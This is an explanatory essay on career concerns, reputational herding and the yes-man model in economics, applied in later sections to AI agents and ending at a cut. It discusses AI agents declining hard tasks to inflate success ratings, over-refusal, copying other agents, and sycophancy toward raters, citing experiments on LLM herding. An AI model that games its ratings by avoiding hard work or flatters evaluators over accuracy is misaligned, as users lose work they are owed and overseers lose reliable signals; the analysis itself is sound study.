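In the late 1980s, New York State began publishing heart surgery results. One surgeon complained that "the so-called best surgeons are only doing the most straightforward cases." Hörner and Samuelson (2025), in *What You Don’t Know May Be Good For You*, use this example to introduce a model of experts who choose their clients. Every expert succeeds with easy clients, but only able experts always succeed with hard ones. A public report card shows each expert's failures but not how hard the cases were. At first, the experts don't know whether they are able.

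Experts with a low enough reputation only ever take easy clients. It would be better if some of them took hard clients, even at a loss, because everyone would learn from the results. Experts with a very high reputation take hard clients immediately. Those in between take easy clients for a random length of time, then switch to hard ones. They gain from waiting because weak experts who take hard clients gradually fail and lose their spotless records. The reputation of the experts who still have spotless records rises, and so does the price a hard client will pay any of them, even one who has taken only easy clients so far.

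The report card helps clients avoid experts who have failed, but Hörner and Samuelson find that the harm from the waiting can outweigh this benefit, in which case clients would be better off without a report card. The problem disappears in a version of the model where the card records breakthroughs, which only able experts achieve and only with hard clients, because an expert then has to take hard clients to build a reputation.

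A marketplace that rated AI agents by their success rate would create the same temptation. An agent that succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and takes equal numbers of each, would be rated 89%. A weaker agent that succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones could get 95% by declining everything hard. Anyone who used these ratings to choose between the two for a hard task would pick the weaker agent.

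### When gambling pays

Career concerns can also make an agent seek out decisions that would reveal its ability. Suppose a principal keeps any agent whose perceived ability is at least 0.5. An agent at 0.6 is safe if it does routine work, so it has no reason to take a task that might move its reputation to 0.9 or 0.3. An agent at 0.4 will be dropped if nothing changes, so a task that might move it to 0.8 or 0 gives it an even chance of being kept. Agents can also have reason to take such risks when most of the rewards go to those at the top. If a router sends nearly every query to the model with the best reputation, the second-best model has little to lose from a risky test.

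Investment funds can be used to test this because their managers' choices and results are public. Inflows typically rise steeply with performance among the best funds, while poor performers lose comparatively little money, so a fund that is behind may gain from a gamble. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1995) found that growth funds between 1982 and 1992 changed the riskiness of their portfolios between September and December in line with these incentives. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that before 2000, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. This risk-taking declined along with the extra reward for reaching the top.

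A fund company wants new money, but its manager also wants to keep her job. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who were running growth or growth-and-income funds at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if she left a fund and then either disappeared from the industry's records or managed less money elsewhere. By this definition, 15.5% of managers were terminated each year. For a manager of average age, about 44, earning a return ten percentage points below the average manager's increased the probability of termination by about 7 points. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was about 14 points. This fits the idea that employers are still learning about younger managers.

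Among managers under 45, each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market, after adjusting for risk, raised the probability of termination by about 1.7 points. Each point by which it beat the market lowered that probability by only about 0.3. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing five points would therefore raise a young manager's chance of termination by about 3.5 points on average. There was no clear asymmetry for managers aged 45 or over.

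Young managers behaved as if they knew this. A manager ten years older than average took about 7% more unsystematic risk, the part of a fund's risk that comes from departing from the market as a whole. A manager ten years younger than average stayed about 11% closer to the typical fund's mix of industries. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, an unusual mix raised the probability of termination by another 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a 45-year-old.

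These results are good evidence that young managers have a career reason to be cautious and that they are more cautious than older ones, but they don't establish that the career reason causes the caution. Chevalier and Ellison couldn't see the managers' pay contracts, and some of the departures they counted may have been voluntary. The results also fit poorly with Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers will be bold. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that young fund managers probably don't yet know how good they are, so they have no private confidence to show off.

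A threat of dismissal doesn't always make people gamble either. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, examined the holdings of American share funds from 1980 to 2003. In rising markets, when jobs were fairly safe and success paid well, managers who were behind at midyear increased their risk more than those who were ahead. In falling markets, when dismissal was more likely, they increased it less than those who were ahead. Kempf and colleagues note that a manager close to dismissal may gamble if she thinks only about her present job. But if she expects to look for another one, a disastrous result could end her career in the industry. The agent at 0.4 in the example above gambles because being dismissed at 0 is no worse for it than being dismissed at 0.4, whereas most fund managers are worse off if they are dismissed after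 a worse result.

### Caution and persistence in AI agents

There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents decline, defer or choose easier tasks to protect their perceived ability. Models are known to sometimes refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, but this can have another cause. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. It would do so whether or not anyone was recording its failures.

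Ordinary scoring can also produce caution. Suppose that in training an agent receives 1 point for a correct answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. It then maximises its score by attempting only tasks at which it has more than a 75% chance of success. If a wrong answer harms users three times as much as a correct one helps them, this caution is right. If it does less harm than that, the agent is too cautious because the penalty is too high, and this can happen even if the agent has no stake in how able it looks.

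A refusal may also be a poor way to protect a reputation. Holmström's manager loses nothing by not acting, because nobody knows whether she had a good project. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug knows there was a task, and may conclude that an agent that refuses couldn't do it. Refusing protects an agent's perceived ability only if the evaluator ignores refusals, for example by rating only completed tasks, or accepts another explanation for them. An agent might offer one by citing a safety rule or asking the user to decide. But agents often have good reasons to do both, so deferring to the user isn't evidence of a reputational motive either.

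An experiment could separate these causes by giving an agent the same tasks with the same real consequences of failure, and changing only whether the results affect its future use. An agent with a career concern should become bolder when nobody records the result, or when the evaluator fully adjusts for the task's difficulty. A sharper test, based on Holmström's two projects, would let the agent choose between two tasks at which it is equally likely to succeed, only one of which separates strong models from weak ones. An agent that simply dislikes errors has no reason to prefer either task, while one protecting a middling reputation should choose the task that reveals less about its ability.

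Explaining persistence requires a similar comparison. A coding agent may stick to a bad design because its earlier messages are still in the text it works from and make similar output more likely. It may also be right to persist, if switching would take more work than it saves. Prendergast and Stole's explanation applies only if the evaluator knows about the earlier decision. An experimenter could therefore leave the agent's earlier plan in its working text in every run, but in only half of them tell the agent that the evaluator had seen the plan. If the agent abandoned a bad plan more readily when it believed that nobody else had seen it, concern for its reputation would be a plausible cause of its persistence.

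## Copying other agents to avoid being wrong alone

An evaluator who asks several agents the same question can compare their answers, so an agent may protect its perceived ability by repeating the answer others have already given. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. The young fund managers who stayed close to the typical fund's mix of industries seemed to follow the same reasoning.

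*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the standard explanation. It shows that a manager who cares about her reputation in the labour market can rationally copy another manager's investment, even if she has good private information against it. Economists call this reputational herding.

### Why disagreement looks like weakness

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and the same conditions determine whether both investments pay off. Before deciding, each manager receives a private signal, good or bad. An able manager's signal is informative and a weak manager's is noise, but neither manager knows which kind she is. Evaluators see both decisions and later the result, then revise their opinion of each manager.

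The key assumption is that able managers study the same facts, so they make the same mistake when those facts are misleading, while weak managers make mistakes independently. Disagreement between two managers is therefore a sign that at least one of them is weak.

Suppose the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each manager is equally likely to be able or weak. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always receive the same signal. A weak manager's signal is a coin toss. The evaluator assumes that each manager's decision honestly reports their signal.

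Consider a second manager who turns out to be wrong when the first was right. If both were able, this couldn't happen. If only she was able, it would happen with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If only the first was able, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and if both were weak it is 0.25. The four combinations were equally likely to begin with, so the probability that she is able is now 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.25), or 0.13. The same calculation gives the other three cases:

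| | Second manager right | Second manager wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the first | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Different decision | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A manager who succeeds alone ends up with a better reputation (0.53) than one who fails along with the other manager (0.46), so Keynes's remark isn't literally true here. But if the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, the two signals cancel out because they are equally reliable, and her odds of success are back to even. She copies him because her expected reputation is then (0.65 + 0.46)/2, or 0.56, compared with (0.53 + 0.13)/2, or 0.33, if she follows her own signal.

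An evaluator who understands this will stop treating her agreement as evidence, and her perceived ability will stay at 0.5 whatever the result. Dissenting would still hurt her, because the evaluator would infer that she had a contrary signal and her expected reputation would fall to 0.33. As in Holmström's model of effort, she gains nothing from the distortion but can't do better by abandoning it. Unlike in that model, the evaluator also loses information. He learns nothing about her ability, and he hears only one manager's opinion despite consulting two.

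Copying can also cost the firm money. Suppose a good investment earns 10 and a bad one loses 12. The first manager's signal is right 65% of the time, so if it is good, he should invest, for an average gain of 2.3. If the second manager's signal is then bad, the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, which means an average loss of 1, but she copies him and invests anyway.

### How much depends on shared mistakes

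Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result required able managers' mistakes to be at least partly correlated, and in this example it does. If able managers received their signals independently, the evaluator could ignore the first manager when judging the second. The second manager's reputation would be 0.62 if she was right and 0.29 if she was wrong. If her signal contradicted the first manager's choice and she had even odds of being right either way, she would expect a reputation of 0.45 whether she copied or dissented, so she would have no reason to copy.

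In a comment published under the same title in 2000, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this tie arises only because the investment was exactly as likely to be good as bad at the start. Suppose instead that everyone initially gives it a 60% chance of being good, and the first manager invests. If the second manager has a bad signal, the two signals again cancel out, but the chance is now 60%. She can expect a reputation of 0.48 if she invests and 0.42 if she doesn't, so she copies him even though able managers' mistakes are independent.

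Even odds delay herding but don't prevent it. If the first two managers report honestly and both invest, a third with a bad signal still thinks there is a 65% chance that the investment is good. She expects 0.50 from copying them and 0.40 from dissenting. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that herding is certain to start if the line of such managers is long enough.

Shared mistakes add to the pressure to copy, and in some settings a copied error can't last without them. Suppose managers occasionally receive conclusive evidence. If their mistakes are independent, a manager who has proof that everyone before her was wrong will say so, which corrects the error. If able managers' signals agree, she may keep quiet despite having proof. Ottaviani and Sørensen found this more likely when the first manager has a high reputation and when able managers are only slightly better than weak ones, because she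 then has little to gain from contradicting him.

### Copying because others know something

People also copy one another when nobody is judging them. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices because those choices carry information. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this in 1992.

Suppose a line of investors decide in turn whether to put their own money into the same venture, and a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses. Each has a private signal that is right 65% of the time, and sees what the earlier investors did but not their signals. If the first two invest, the third should invest even if her own signal is bad, because two good signals outweigh it. The fourth knows this and learns nothing from the third's choice, so she and everyone after her are in the same position. If investors who face even odds follow their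 own signals, a long line settles on the wrong choice about 22% of the time. Adding more investors doesn't lower that rate, although their pooled signals would almost certainly give the right answer.

The third investor here does what the third manager did in the reputational model with independent mistakes. An observer who sees only identical decisions can't tell which motive produced them, or whether anyone copied. Devenow and Welch (1996) point out that many investors may buy the same popular stock because the same news reached them all.

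A career concern can sometimes preserve information that investors risking their own money would hide. If a good investment in the example instead earns 12 and a bad one loses 10, an investor with her own money at stake and a bad signal will copy a predecessor who invested, because even odds now mean an average gain of 1. In the version with independent mistakes, a manager who cares only about her reputation is indifferent at even odds. She may as well follow her own signal, and later managers can then learn from her choice.

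If the two managers judge unrelated investments, the first manager's decision contains no information that could help the second, so a cascade can't start. The second manager would have a reason to copy the first only if able managers' mistakes were correlated across the two investments, which Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt is realistic.

### When standing out pays

In the example, neither manager knew whether she was able. A manager who has reason to think she is able may want to show it by disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen, building on work by Brett Trueman and by Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier, suppose that each manager also receives a private hint about her own ability. With the numbers above and identical signals for able managers, a manager who learns from her hint that she has more than a two-thirds chance of being able will follow her own signal and contradict her predecessor.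 If able managers' signals are independent, the threshold is about 0.55. Some less promising managers then also dissent to pass for promising ones, even when copying would have been the better decision, which economists call anti-herding.

An agent may also want to stand out because of how the market values experts. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assumed that an expert is most valuable when she is the only able one. They found that if being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first.

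The earlier example shows how large the premium would have to be. If two able managers always receive the same signal, a manager who dissents can't be one of two able managers, so if she is able, she is the only one. When her signal is contrary, dissenting gives her an expected 0.33 probability of being thought the only able manager. Copying gives her a 0.19 probability of that and a 0.37 probability of being thought one of two. She will therefore dissent if being the only able manager is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two. If it is worth more than about 11 times as much, she will contradict the first manager even when her own signal agrees with his. An evaluator who understood this would then learn as little from her choice as if she always copied him.

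In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy studied careerist decision makers who can ask others for advice. They contradict public information too often, including other people's recommendations, and some avoid consulting advisers even though advice is free. Their advisers may slant their reports in response, even if they care only about the outcome.

In this theory, career concerns are therefore more likely to lead to copying when agents know little about their own ability and the market has room for many able agents. When agents know their ability well, or most of the reward goes to one winner, they may exaggerate their differences instead.

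### What financial analysts do

Financial analysts are a convenient group for studying copying because many of them forecast the same company's earnings, their forecasts are public, and the company soon announces the true figure. The average of their forecasts is called the consensus.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. They stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did, were less likely to issue timely forecasts and revised their forecasts more often.

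The finding about dismissals is the strongest part of this evidence because it shows that boldness harms an analyst's career beyond the harm from being wrong. The finding about forecasts can be explained without career concerns. A newcomer with less information of her own should give more weight to what others think, so she will end up closer to the consensus whether or not she fears for her job. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts who were experienced, had been accurate before and worked for large brokerages, and less common among those who followed many industries. They considered this consistent with theories that link boldness to both career concerns and ability.

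To detect herding, a researcher needs to know whether an analyst published what she believed. The researcher can infer this without seeing her private forecast, from how often the published one turns out too high or too low. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share and she privately expects $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, the true figure should be equally likely to fall above or below it. If she moves towards the consensus and publishes $1.05, the true figure will be higher more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.20, it will be lower more than half the time. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann apply the same reasoning to exchange-rate forecasts.

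Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test of herding that accounts for shared information and unexpected industry-wide shocks. They found that analysts systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, which is the opposite of herding. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts on average gave their private information too much weight. They did so more when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus, and less, or not at all, when it was less favourable. The distortion grew when analysts had more to gain from it or less to lose, so Jiang and Chen attributed it more to incentives than to psychological bias. A wish to look accurate wouldn't obviously lead analysts to favour good news over bad, so they probably had other incentives too.

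These results don't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues. All analysts may exaggerate, and inexperienced ones may exaggerate less because bold forecasts are riskier for them. But the results count against the simple view that analysts stay close to the consensus.

Analysts also recommend whether to buy or sell a stock, and the evidence suggests that they herd when they do. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that stock prices reacted more strongly when analysts moved their recommendations away from the consensus than when they moved closer to it. Investors seem to know that analysts tend to follow one another, and so pay more attention to one who doesn't. Analysts at large brokerages herded more in their recommendations, although Clement and Tse found that such analysts were bolder in their forecasts.

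None of these studies could add or remove the career concern. *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) came closer in a laboratory experiment. Participants traded in sequence, and others, acting as employers, set the traders' wages after seeing their trades but not their ability. A sizeable fraction of traders followed an established trend even when they had no reputation to protect, and adding reputational concerns didn't seem to produce much more herding. Laboratory stakes are smaller than those of a career, but the experiment shows how easily a researcher could mistake ordinary trend-following for reputational herding.

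### Herding in populations of AI agents

AI agents also follow trends when they have no reputation at stake. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people sampled unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. They gave each of 168,480 agents, built on 13 language models, a short profile with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

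For each model, the researchers created 17 separate markets. In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without knowing what the others had chosen, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal to the model. In eight more, 720 agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the last eight, the researchers also listed the songs in order of popularity. Every market started with no recommendations, so if copying had no effect, all the markets for a given model should have ended up with similar favourites.

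They did not. The researchers measured how far the shares of recommendations in a market departed from those in the independent one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share in the market where agents could see the counts, q is its share in the independent market, and the sum covers all the songs. The divergence is zero when the shares match. If two songs split recommendations evenly in the independent market and 80 to 20 in the other, it is about 0.19. When agents saw only the counts, the divergence averaged over the models was about nine times as large as in the human data. When the list was also sorted by popularity, it was about four times as large as in the human data.

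Early choices had a lasting effect. In the popularity-ordered markets, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. In 15 of the 16 human markets, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the AI markets, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and the average change in the popularity-ordered ones was close to zero.

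More capable models herded less. Models that reason at length before answering diverged much less from their independent choices than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level in the popularity-ordered markets, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 in those markets and −0.55 in markets where the agents saw only the counts. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility to herding on simple tasks like this one to keep falling as models improve, but greater capability did not reliably make the markets correct themselves.

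The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People were also much more likely than the agents to pick songs near the top of a list, so list position may explain some of the apparent herding by people in the markets that ordered songs by popularity. That would make the gap in herding between people and the agents larger than it appears.

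The agents in this experiment had no career at stake, since each acted once, nobody graded its choices, and its future use didn't depend on them. Some of the copying may have been sensible, because an agent that knows only a song's title can reasonably take its popularity as a hint that the lyrics are worth reading. Some may have been a habit learned from training text in which people like popular things, or from feedback that rewarded agreement. The experiment therefore shows that AI agents can herd strongly without a career concern, so copying alone doesn't establish a reputational motive.

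Hashemi and colleagues review other experiments in which a model sees other agents' answers before giving its own. An explanation based on information partly fits these results too. One study found that models conformed more when they were uncertain and when the other agents were numerous and sounded confident, which is when those agents' answers should count for more. But another found that wrong answers from peers did more harm than right answers did good, so models don't seem to use this information well.

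A reputational version of the song experiment would keep the counts the same and tell only some of the agents that an evaluator would compare their choices and reuse the best-rated agents. Both groups would get the same information from the counts, so any extra copying by the agents who knew about the evaluator would be evidence of a career concern. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that such incentives could increase herding, but they didn't test them.

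### When models make the same mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein's explanation requires both that agents have a stake in looking able and that agreement is a sign of ability. Agreement is a sign of ability when able agents tend to make the same mistakes and weak agents make different ones. Language models may not fit this pattern, because many of them learn from much the same text, so weak models may also make the same mistakes.

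*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models shared more mistakes if they had the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

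This makes agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Its effect on agreement as a sign of ability depends on which models share their mistakes. In the example of the two managers, the incentives change if weak managers also always receive the same signal as each other, even though it is still no better than a coin toss. If the two managers then disagree, exactly one of them is able, and before the result is known, each is equally likely to be the able one. The second manager, with a contrary signal, can now expect a reputation of 0.50 from dissenting and 0.45 from copying, compared with 0.33 and 0.56 before, so there is no longer a reputational reason to copy. Some of that reason returns if the best models share more mistakes than weak ones do, as the finding about accurate models suggests they might.

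It also matters whether the evaluator knows any of this. Suppose a program asks five agents yes-or-no questions and rates each agent by how often it agrees with the majority. Four of them run on the same model, which is right 80% of the time, and always give the same answer. The fifth runs on a different model, makes its mistakes independently and is right 90% of the time. It will agree with the majority on only 74% of questions, so the program will rate the most accurate agent last.

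## Agreeing with the evaluator: the yes-man model

An evaluator who can't check an answer may have only her own opinion to compare it with. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast argues that when firms rely on a supervisor's judgement of how well someone works, workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This incentive comes from the firm's need to motivate workers, so it exists even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

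### Paying for a match

Suppose a firm wants to know how long a project will take. The harder a worker studies the question, the more accurate his answer will be. The firm can't observe his effort, and it won't learn the truth in time to judge him by it. His supervisor has her own rough estimate. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes Prendergast's model, in which the worker earns a reward if his report is close enough to her estimate.

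This rule encourages effort because the worker and the supervisor are estimating the same thing. Suppose the worker's finding has an error variance of 1 and the supervisor's estimate has an error variance of 4, with independent errors and no other information about the project. The squared gap between the two then averages 5. If the worker had been lazy and his error variance were 4, it would average 8. As long as he knows nothing of her opinion, his best guess at her estimate is his own finding, since she is as likely to be too high as too low. He can therefore expect to earn the most by reporting his finding honestly.

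Suppose a remark in a meeting gives him a hint of her estimate, with an error variance of 1. As evidence about the project, the hint has an error variance of 5, because it contains her error as well as its own. The best estimate of the truth weights each piece of evidence by its precision, so it puts 5/6 on his finding and 1/6 on the hint. The best match to her estimate reverses these weights, because the hint predicts her estimate with an error variance of 1 and his finding predicts it with one of 5. If he found that the project will take 100 days and the hint suggests she expects 112, his honest answer is 102 and the answer that pays best is 110.

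Unlike the evaluators in Holmström's model of effort, this supervisor can't subtract the distortion exactly, because even if she knows which weights the worker used, she doesn't know how far his hint was off. Working back from his report to his finding multiplies the hint's error by five, so the finding she recovers has an error variance of 26 instead of 1. When she combines it with her own estimate, her final error variance is 3.47. It would have been 0.8 if he had told her his finding, and 4 if she had asked nobody.

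### Effort or honesty

The rule also rewards the worker more for learning the boss's opinion than for studying the project. In the example, perfect knowledge of the project would reduce the average squared gap from 5 to 4, while the hint reduces it to 0.83. In *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a worker may earn a large reward for finding out what the boss thinks, although a boss who wants a good estimate gains nothing from that effort. Once the worker has the hint, he also has little reason to study the project. Cutting his own error variance from 4 to 1 then reduces the gap by only about 0.06, compared with 3 without the hint.

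The firm could pay a flat wage instead. The worker would then have no reason to slant his report, but also no reason to work hard. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep their workers honest. In the example, suppose a worker on a flat wage only glances at the project, forms an estimate with an error variance of 9 and reports it truthfully. The supervisor's final estimate then has an error variance of 2.77, lower than the 3.47 she gets with a diligent yes-man.

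Prendergast also expected that workers' wish to conform would make decision-making more centralised. The example suggests that this is partly because a supervisor who gains so little from asking workers may as well decide alone. These losses can occur even when workers don't dislike risk, unlike the caution in Holmström's first example.

Supervisors can become yes-men too. A firm that suspects a supervisor of favouring her friends could check her ratings against its own impression, but that would give her a reason to report what she expects the firm to have seen. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel list the creation of yes-men among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly. They argue that firms instead make pay less sensitive to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though everyone knows the rules will sometimes give the wrong result.

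Block (2001) replied in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, so the problem is really in government, where no market corrects it. But a firm suffers from competition only when it does worse than its rivals, and if no firm can observe the truth, they all face the same choice between effort and honesty.

### Contracts that restore honesty

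Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to choose between effort and truthful reporting. They show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker to do both. The firm then does as well as it would if it could observe everything.

A simple contract shows how this could work in the example. The firm asks the worker for two numbers, his own finding and what he has heard of the supervisor's opinion. It then calculates the best match itself, by adding 1/6 of the first number to 5/6 of the second, and pays him according to how close the result is to her estimate. He can't improve the match by lying about either number, so he may as well tell the truth, and the supervisor gets his finding undistorted.

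To use this contract, the firm has to know how accurate the finding, the hint and the supervisor's estimate are, and the supervisor has to settle on her estimate before she sees the worker's report. The firm must also tie 54 times as much pay to each unit of squared gap to give the worker the same reason to study the project as he had without a hint, because the hint already brings him close to her estimate. A worker who dislikes risk or can't afford a large penalty might refuse such terms. The higher stakes would also multiply his reward for learning more about her opinion, so the contract works best when hints arrive by accident and he can't go looking for them.

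### Why bosses announce their opinions

Hanson thought Prendergast's paper insightful but objected that it doesn't describe most real yes-men. In the model, a boss should hide her estimate until the worker has reported, because a worker who knows it can repeat it and earn the full reward without doing any work. Real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions clear and let their subordinates talk to one another.

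Hanson suggested that such bosses may be showing dominance, or may have bosses of their own who can't observe the truth either. If a manager's staff disagree with her, her superiors may conclude that she is incompetent, so she makes sure that her staff know what to say. Openly demanding agreement would also look incompetent, so she claims to welcome dissent while suppressing it. Her own boss could probably see through this but may prefer not to, perhaps because of having hired her. Hanson offers no data for this account, but it explains the open announcements that the original model leaves puzzling.

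A manager may also have a more innocent reason to share her opinion. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's own model, the worker gains when the manager's final estimate turns out to be close to the truth, as when a new drug passes its clinical trials, so he has no reason to slant his report. If she shares her information, he tends to rely on it and work less, but it also directs his search and saves him from rediscovering what she already knows. She does better to share when this guidance saves him enough effort. Otherwise, she may pretend to know nothing. Because he suspects this, he holds back some effort even when she really is uninformed, so she would share more often if she could commit herself in advance.

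Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, begin where Hanson says real bosses do, with a manager who declares her opinion first. She likes workers who agree with her and inflates her ratings of them, while the firm cuts her pay if her ratings depart from its own observations. The worker dislikes misstating his opinion, so he compromises:

reported opinion = (k × manager's opinion + (1 + c) × own opinion) ÷ (k + 1 + c)

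Here c is the cost of the worker's effort. k is larger when the manager's rating has more influence on his pay, and smaller when the firm penalises biased ratings more heavily. If k and c are both 1, a worker whose true opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 will tell a manager whose opinion is 0.8 that his own is 0.4. He also puts in less effort than he would if he were honest. The result about effort is less informative than it looks, because Rusinowska and Vergopoulos assume that pretending makes effort more costly.

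### When agreement passes for ability

Prendergast's pay rule rewards agreement directly, so a worker would slant his report even if everyone already knew his ability. A career concern works through others' beliefs about the worker's ability, and it can produce the same behaviour without such a rule. In Hanson's account, for example, superiors take disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent a yes-or-no question, and everyone initially gives "yes" a 60% chance of being right. As in the example of the two managers, the agent doesn't know whether he is able, and his private signal is right 80% of the time if he is and half the time if he isn't. His signal says "no", which lowers the probability of "yes" to 45% in his own mind. The evaluator assumes that he answers according to his signal. The table gives the perceived ability he can expect, starting from 0.5:

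| | He says "yes" | He says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The truth never comes out | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The truth always comes out | 0.43 | 0.47 |

If the truth never comes out, the evaluator can judge the agent only by whether his answer seems likely to be right. An able agent is more likely than a weak one to agree with a well-founded opinion, so she reasonably thinks better of him when he agrees, and he gains by hiding his signal. If the truth always comes out, he does better to say "no". The two answers serve him equally well when the truth has a 63% chance of coming out.

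The pressure to agree increases with the evaluator's confidence. If she were 90% sure of "yes" and never learned the truth, agreement would raise his perceived ability to 0.60 and disagreement would lower it to 0.34. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that employees competing for promotion likewise become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. The paper's suggested remedies include having a committee judge the employees, so that no one supervisor's opinion matters so much, and, more surprisingly, making the promotion worth more.

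The effects of the two mechanisms should differ more as an agent gains experience. A career concern fades as evaluators learn how able he is, but a rule that pays for agreement itself gives him as much reason to slant his thousandth report as his first. The distinction also matters for language models trained on people's ratings, since a rater may reward agreement without forming any view of the model's ability.

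### Evidence on conformity to superiors

There is little evidence from workplaces. In *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) concluded that economists still knew little about how firms motivate people whose output is hard to measure, and had made little progress in distinguishing between the plausible theories. In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) wrote that they knew of no earlier empirical study by economists of people adopting a superior's opinions to win favour.

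Three related studies examined personal influence and favouritism at work, but none compared what subordinates told a superior with what they privately believed. Westphal and Stern surveyed large American companies and found that managers used personal influence as a substitute for elite credentials to get board seats. Bandiera and colleagues found that managers on fixed wages favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability. In a survey of 302 senior executives, 84% said favouritism existed in their company and 23% admitted to it.

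Robin and colleagues made that comparison in a laboratory in Lyon with 500 students. Each student first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposed carbon tax and the legalisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. The students then formed groups of four. Three members answered general-knowledge questions, and the fourth chose which of them would get 10 points, while the other two got 5. The three learned the fourth member's opinion on one of the topics and could privately change their own before the fourth member saw it. In a control version, the 10 points went to one of the three at random.

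When opinions differed at the start, 56.6% of answers moved towards the opinion of the person who controlled the pay, compared with 31.6% when chance determined the pay. Exact matches made up 11.2% of answers in the first case and 4.6% in the second. Robin and colleagues describe most of the conformity as strategic, but by simple subtraction the prospect of reward accounts for 25 of the 56.6 percentage points, which is less than half. The rest would apparently have happened anyway, because people like to conform or are unsure of their own opinion. People moved less if they held their original opinion strongly or had to pay to change it.

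Most of the people in charge gave the high payment to whoever had answered the most questions correctly, but having an opinion similar to theirs also improved a person's chances of getting it. A similar opinion helped less when the people in charge knew that the others could have changed their opinions. It also helped less, though it still helped, when the pay of the people in charge depended on how well the group had answered.

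This is good evidence that people will change a stated opinion to please someone who controls their pay. It is weaker evidence for Prendergast's mechanism, because the opinions weren't estimates of anything the payer needed to know. It also gives little support to the idea that the payers took agreement as a sign of ability. If they had, they should have relied less on opinions when the quiz measured ability better, but doubling the number of questions and giving everyone the same ones had little effect. Robin and colleagues think the payers simply preferred people who thought as they did.

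## Whether AI sycophancy is the yes-man effect

AI sycophancy is a tendency to favour what a user or evaluator believes or wants over what is accurate. It resembles the yes-man effect and may partly share its cause. Developers train language models on people's ratings, and raters may prefer answers that match their own opinions, as the people in charge of the pay did in the Lyon experiment. But while a yes-man agrees for a reward, a language model may also agree because it takes the user's opinion as evidence, because it has learned to imitate assistants that give in, or because it is playing a character who would agree.

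### Raters in the supervisor's place

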